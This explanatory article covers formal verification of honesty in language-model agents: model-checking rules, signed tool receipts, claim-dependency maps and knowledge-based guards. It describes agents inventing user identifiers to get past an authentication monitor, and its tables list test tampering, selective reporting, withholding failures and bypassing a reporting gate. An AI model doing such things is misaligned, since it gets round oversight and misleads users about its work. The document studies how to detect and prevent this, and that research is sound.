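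| Formula that passes in the formal model | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ, where φ is a plain fact | yes | there are fewer states in which φ could fail |
| AG(say_i φ → K_i φ), where φ is a plain fact | yes | removing states can only add to what i knows |
| AG ¬K_j φ (j never learns φ) | no | with fewer states, j may be able to work out φ |
| EF φ | no | the language model may never take the run that leads to φ |

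For example, if the inspector in the formal model may say anything, the owner learns nothing about the gauge from its messages. If the real inspector always reports the reading, the owner learns the reading from every message. So a check that the owner never learns the reading would pass in the formal model and fail in the real system. The formula "no lie succeeds" has the same problem, because it also requires the owner to lack a particular belief. If the honesty formula holds in the formal model, it also holds in the real system, even when belief is defined as knowledge on the assumption that certain components work.

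A check may fail because of a run that the real language model would never produce. The designer can then change the surrounding code so that this run is impossible, whatever the language model outputs.

### What researchers have verified so far

Dantas and colleagues examined 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026. Several of the systems they cover check or restrict a language model's surroundings in this way. AgentProof extracts a graph from an agent's workflow before the workflow runs. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule about human approval, and the check took under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the language model generates its output. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% in tests on retail and airline tasks.

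None of this work is meant to verify honesty. The survey compares seven systems by the kinds of safety they address: the order of actions, memory and personal data, tool use, credentials, interaction between agents, and attacks. It has no category for honesty or deception. The formal languages it lists describe time, plans, programs and probabilities, but not knowledge or belief. The two multi-agent studies that use model checking treat the whole system as a single machine, so they cannot represent what one agent knows about another. The survey may have missed relevant work, since a repeated search found eleven eligible studies it left out.

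Checking credentials comes closest to checking honesty, because an agent that supplies an invented customer number is making a false statement to a program. Six of the seven systems do not address invented credentials, and the seventh, Agent-C, does so only partly. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication. The study used only two language models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its finding as very low. They suggest comparing every identifier with a list of genuine ones, which would check the agent's statement against a record instead of against the agent's beliefs.

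### A rule that uses the log in place of belief

Suppose a coding agent can edit a program, run a test on it and report the result to a user. The code around the language model writes each result to a log that the model cannot alter. The rule is that the agent may report "test passed" only if the log records a pass.

In ISPL, the language model's protocol is one line, and the code around it needs five lines of evolution. Here LM is the language model, and the Environment determines what the test returns.

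```
-- protocol of the language model
Other : {run_test, edit, claim_pass, claim_fail, idle};

-- evolution of the surrounding code
log=pass and delivered=none if LM.Action=run_test and
                               Environment.Action=give_pass;
log=fail and delivered=none if LM.Action=run_test and
                               Environment.Action=give_fail;
log=none and delivered=none if LM.Action=edit;
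delivered=pass if LM.Action=claim_pass and log=pass;
delivered=fail if LM.Action=claim_fail and log=fail;
```

The last two lines are a gate. The language model may claim a pass at any time, but the claim reaches the user only if the log agrees. With "reported_pass" for delivered=pass and "logged_pass" for log=pass, the formula to check is

AG(reported_pass → logged_pass).

The table compares this system with three variants, using results calculated by hand. At the start, the program may be working or broken, the log is empty and the user has received nothing. After an edit, the program may again be working or broken. The last column shows whether the user receives "test passed" only when the program works.

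| System | Reachable states | Log rule | "Test passed" only for a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, perfect test | 6 | passes | passes |
| Gate, test that can miss a fault | 8 | passes | fails |
| Gate, perfect test, edits do not clear the log | 10 | passes | fails |
| No gate, perfect test | 12 | fails | fails |

In the third system, the agent can pass the test, break the program with an edit and then report the earlier result. The rule allows the report because the log still contains a pass. To prevent this, each log entry should record which version of the program the test ran on, and the gate should compare that version with the current one.

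The rule in effect treats the log as a belief base. Unlike an agent that can write to its own belief base, this one cannot store a sentence there just before asserting it. But the log records what the surrounding code observed, which may differ from what the language model believes. The rule therefore misses some lies and blocks some honest mistakes.

| What the language model does | Log | Effect of the rule | Kind of conduct |
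|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the test with one that always succeeds, then reports a pass to suggest that the program works | pass | allows it | half-truth |
| Runs an unreliable test 20 times and mentions only the final run, which passed | pass | allows it | half-truth, if meant to mislead |
| Sees a failure and keeps quiet so that the user will not find out | fail | has nothing to check | withholding |
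| Writes "The test passed" in a free-text summary that bypasses the gate | fail | does not apply | lie |
| Misreads a pass as a failure, but reports a pass | pass | allows it | lie that happens to be true |
| Misreads a failure as a pass and reports a pass | fail | blocks it | honest mistake |

The surrounding code could prevent the second and third cases by sending every result directly to the user. It could prevent the fourth by allowing only typed messages, but the user would then lose the agent's explanations. Preventing the first case requires a rule about who may change the test.

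An auditor can also apply the rule to past runs. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) checks recorded sequences of states and actions against declared rules. The paper does not concern language models, but its "inhibits" rule type fits this case. An "inhibits" rule names a condition and an action, and a recorded step breaks the rule if the action takes place while the condition holds. Here the condition would be "the log holds no pass" and the action would be "deliver 'test passed'". The audit finds violations only in the runs it examines, whereas the model checker covers every run of the formal model.

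### Comparing an agent's claims with tool receipts

Most agents write free text, so a log-based check has to find the claims in it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does this. The surrounding code runs each tool and produces a receipt, which it signs with a secret key. The receipt contains the tool's name, a timestamp, the number of results, some extracted facts, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. The language model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but not the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

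The language model then writes its answer and labels the source of each claim. The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified ways of knowing. NabaOS checks each kind of claim differently:

- For something a tool returned directly, it compares the claim with the count and facts in the receipt.
- For an inference, it checks that the premises appear in the receipt.
- For a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the tool returned no results.
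- For an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched the source.

"Alice sent three emails" is a claim of the first kind, while "Alice seems worried" is an inference. If the language model leaves out the labels, NabaOS treats the whole answer as unsupported. Claude left them out in about 8% of its answers, and open-weight models did so in 15%.

Basu says that changing the number of results in a receipt would invalidate its signature, but his formula for the signature does not include the number of results or the extracted facts. Someone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change these fields without invalidating the signature. To detect the change, the system would have to keep the original output and extract the fields again.

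Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. He reports that it detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. A classifier that used only features of the response detected 68%.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
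| Says that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Misstates a fact | 89.1% |
| Misstates a count | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Cites a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These figures do not match the overall result, which should be their average, 87.2%, because the types of error are equally common. False alarms could also be a nuisance in practice. If one answer in 100 contained an error, and the rates of 91% and 4% still applied, only about one alarm in five would be genuine.

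NabaOS checks for unsupported claims, whether or not the agent believes them. It can miss a misleading paraphrase of a tool's output. A dishonest language model could also label its inferences as tool output, and Basu acknowledges that the system relies on the model's cooperation to prevent this. But a false count or an invented tool call contradicts the receipts even if the model mislabels it. Answers that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors occurred because a tool returned wrong data.

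### Checking what a conversation still supports

A claim can match its receipt and still depend on a statement that was later withdrawn. Suppose an agent says that a test passed, concludes that its repair works, and then recommends releasing the program. Later, someone discovers that the test ran on an old version. The conclusion and the recommendation now lack support, although nobody has contradicted either directly.

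The runtime verifier of He and colleagues tracks such dependencies. A language model, the Interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing something or proposing, undermining or revising a hypothesis. An ordinary program then updates a map that records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. A new statement is "grounded" if it corresponds to a claim on the map, and that claim and everything it directly or indirectly depends on still stand. The program checks this by following the links in the map, which takes time proportional to the map's size and doesn't require calling a language model.

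Following the links backwards shows what a withdrawn claim affects. In the example, one step back from the test result leads to the claim about the repair, and another leads to the recommendation. In a test by He and colleagues on 64 scenarios with known dependencies, a one-step search found exactly the right set of affected claims in 13 scenarios, while following all the links did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the full text of about 51,000 tokens, so the map's main advantages here are speed and cost.

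The map made a bigger difference when language models answered questions about facts that had changed. The table compares the map with ordinary retrieval, which selects passages from the conversation without recording whether they are still valid.

| Language model | One fact needed: retrieval | One fact needed: map | Several linked facts: retrieval | Several linked facts: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
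| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3% | 97.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 97.8% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

For these results, the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from the text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three language models tested this way on the two shorter sets of facts.

Natural conversation is harder to interpret. He et al. wrote a 13-turn conversation in which engineers look for a fault. Given full definitions and the current state of the map, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns, GPT-4o in 52% and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. The proofs guarantee that the verifier follows the recorded links correctly, but not that the Interpreter recorded the right ones.

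Even a perfect map would not show whether a speaker is honest. If an agent falsely says "I ran the test and it passed", the Interpreter records an observation, and every conclusion drawn from it counts as grounded until someone challenges it. The verifier treats an observation as a truthful public announcement, so a false one removes the actual world from its formal model. He and colleagues assume that an attacker can choose the next statement but cannot alter the conversation record, whereas a lying participant adds false claims to that record by speaking.

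The grounding check also does not evaluate any belief formulas. The map includes a model of what the participants consider plausible, but the check uses only the links and whether each claim stands, so it is closer to Singh's public commitments than to the honesty formula.

### A guard that consults what agents know

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes EPLA (Epistemic Probabilistic Language Agents), an architecture that uses formulas about knowledge. The language model proposes an action of a fixed type, and a program called the Symbolic Guard decides whether to allow it. The Guard consults an exact record of what each agent knows, not a summary written by the language model. If the Guard allows the action, another component updates the record.

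Nasiri and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who each know one secret. The language model proposes a call between agents a and b, to be made only if a does not yet know b's secret. The Guard permits the call, and both agents then know both secrets. If the language model proposes the same call again, the Guard blocks it because the condition is now false.

As in an interpreted system, an agent knows whatever is true in every history of calls that matches what it has seen. EPLA also gives each history a positive weight for how likely the agent thinks it is, and defines knowledge as probability one. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never changes a Guard decision based on knowledge alone. This is because if φ is false in even one history that the agent considers possible, that history's positive weight keeps the probability of φ below one.

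The main limitation for checking honesty is that the formal model covers only calls, in which both agents automatically share everything they know and so cannot lie. EPLA also allows messages and announcements, but Nasiri and colleagues do not give these a formal meaning, which would require a language for their content, rules about who hears them and a policy on truth. The Guard can label a rejected action as a failure of "truthfulness", but the paper does not define a test for truthfulness.

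The proof that an algorithm can always evaluate the Guard's conditions does not cover formulas with one knowledge operator inside another, as in K_a K_b φ. It covers "a knows that b knows c's secret" only when "b knows c's secret" is treated as a plain fact about what b has received. Checking for deception usually requires nested operators, because a deceiver acts on what it thinks the hearer believes. The paper contains proofs and a design, but no results from a working system.

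### Translating language into formulas

All these methods need a person or program to translate ordinary language into symbols. These translations are often wrong even when they look correct. Dantas and colleagues report that on a benchmark for planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained language model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, a different study reported 44.4% accuracy without help and 86.1% when users could resolve ambiguities. The two benchmarks differ, so these figures do not show which formal language is easier to translate into.

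A mistranslated requirement can make a dishonest system pass. Take the rule "The agent may report a pass only if the test has passed." Here are three possible translations:

| Formula | What it requires | System with the gate | System without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(reported_pass → logged_pass) | every reported pass is in the log | passes | fails |
| AG(logged_pass → reported_pass) | every logged pass has already reached the user | fails | fails |
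| AG(reported_pass → EF logged_pass) | after a reported pass, the log could still come to hold one | passes | passes |

Only the first formula expresses the rule. The third holds even in the system without a gate, where the agent can lie freely, because the agent can always keep editing the program until it works and then run the test. Trying each formula on a system known to break the rule would expose this mistake.

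ToM-LM (Tang and Belle, 2024) answers questions about what people in a story know. It trains a language model on pairs of written problems and their symbolic versions. The language model then translates new problems into symbolic form, and the model checker SMCDEL computes the answers. SMCDEL's reasoning is reliable, but a translation that is wrong about who saw what can still lead to a wrong answer. With a yes-or-no question, a faulty translation may also produce the right answer by luck, so accuracy on the answers doesn't measure how many translations are correct.

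Language models' errors on puzzles about knowledge are a good reason to leave the reasoning to a checker. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 puzzles like the muddy children puzzle, each with ten agents. Many models did well when every agent could see all the others, even if the story was unfamiliar, but accuracy fell sharply when each agent could see only a random selection of the others. A symbolic solver handles both cases by eliminating possible worlds. However, the puzzles do not include deception or private announcements.

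### The dispute over proofs of AI safety

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from the surrounding code to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
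3. a verifier, which produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the small example of the coding agent, the world model is the ISPL file, the specification is the log rule, and the verifier is MCMAS. Supporters of this approach argue that testing gives too little assurance when a failure could be catastrophic, because tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. The proof could be about a neural network's proposed actions, or about a simpler program that restricts them, so it need not explain how the network works.

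In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers that matter most are in the physical world. A proof about a machine or a living cell is only as reliable as the model it uses, and nobody can measure or model such systems completely. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on the world model, which they allow to include uncertainty. This makes their claim more accurate, but someone still has to show that the model omits nothing important.

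Dickson's objection is weaker for the log rule than for most safety properties, because the message and the log are both data inside a computer. The designer still has to trust that the machine runs the program that the checker examined. The objection is much stronger if the specification is "the agent never deceives the user", because the world model then has to predict what a person will conclude from a message, which is the whole difficulty with the half-truths in the earlier table.

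Two years after the proposal, the evidence partly supports each side. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that verify small workflows in under a second, and language models that now write many correct program proofs. One system, DafnyPro, succeeds on 86% of a standard set of problems. But Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is at once reliable, complete, able to handle large systems, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work, and they consider writing the right specification a bigger obstacle than checking it. Existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while software projects may require hundreds.

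Tests are still useful when no proof is available. A single run in which a language model deceives someone disproves the claim that it always behaves well, and may be reason enough for a developer to hold back its release. But if the tests reveal no deception, the developer still has no proof that the model is honest.
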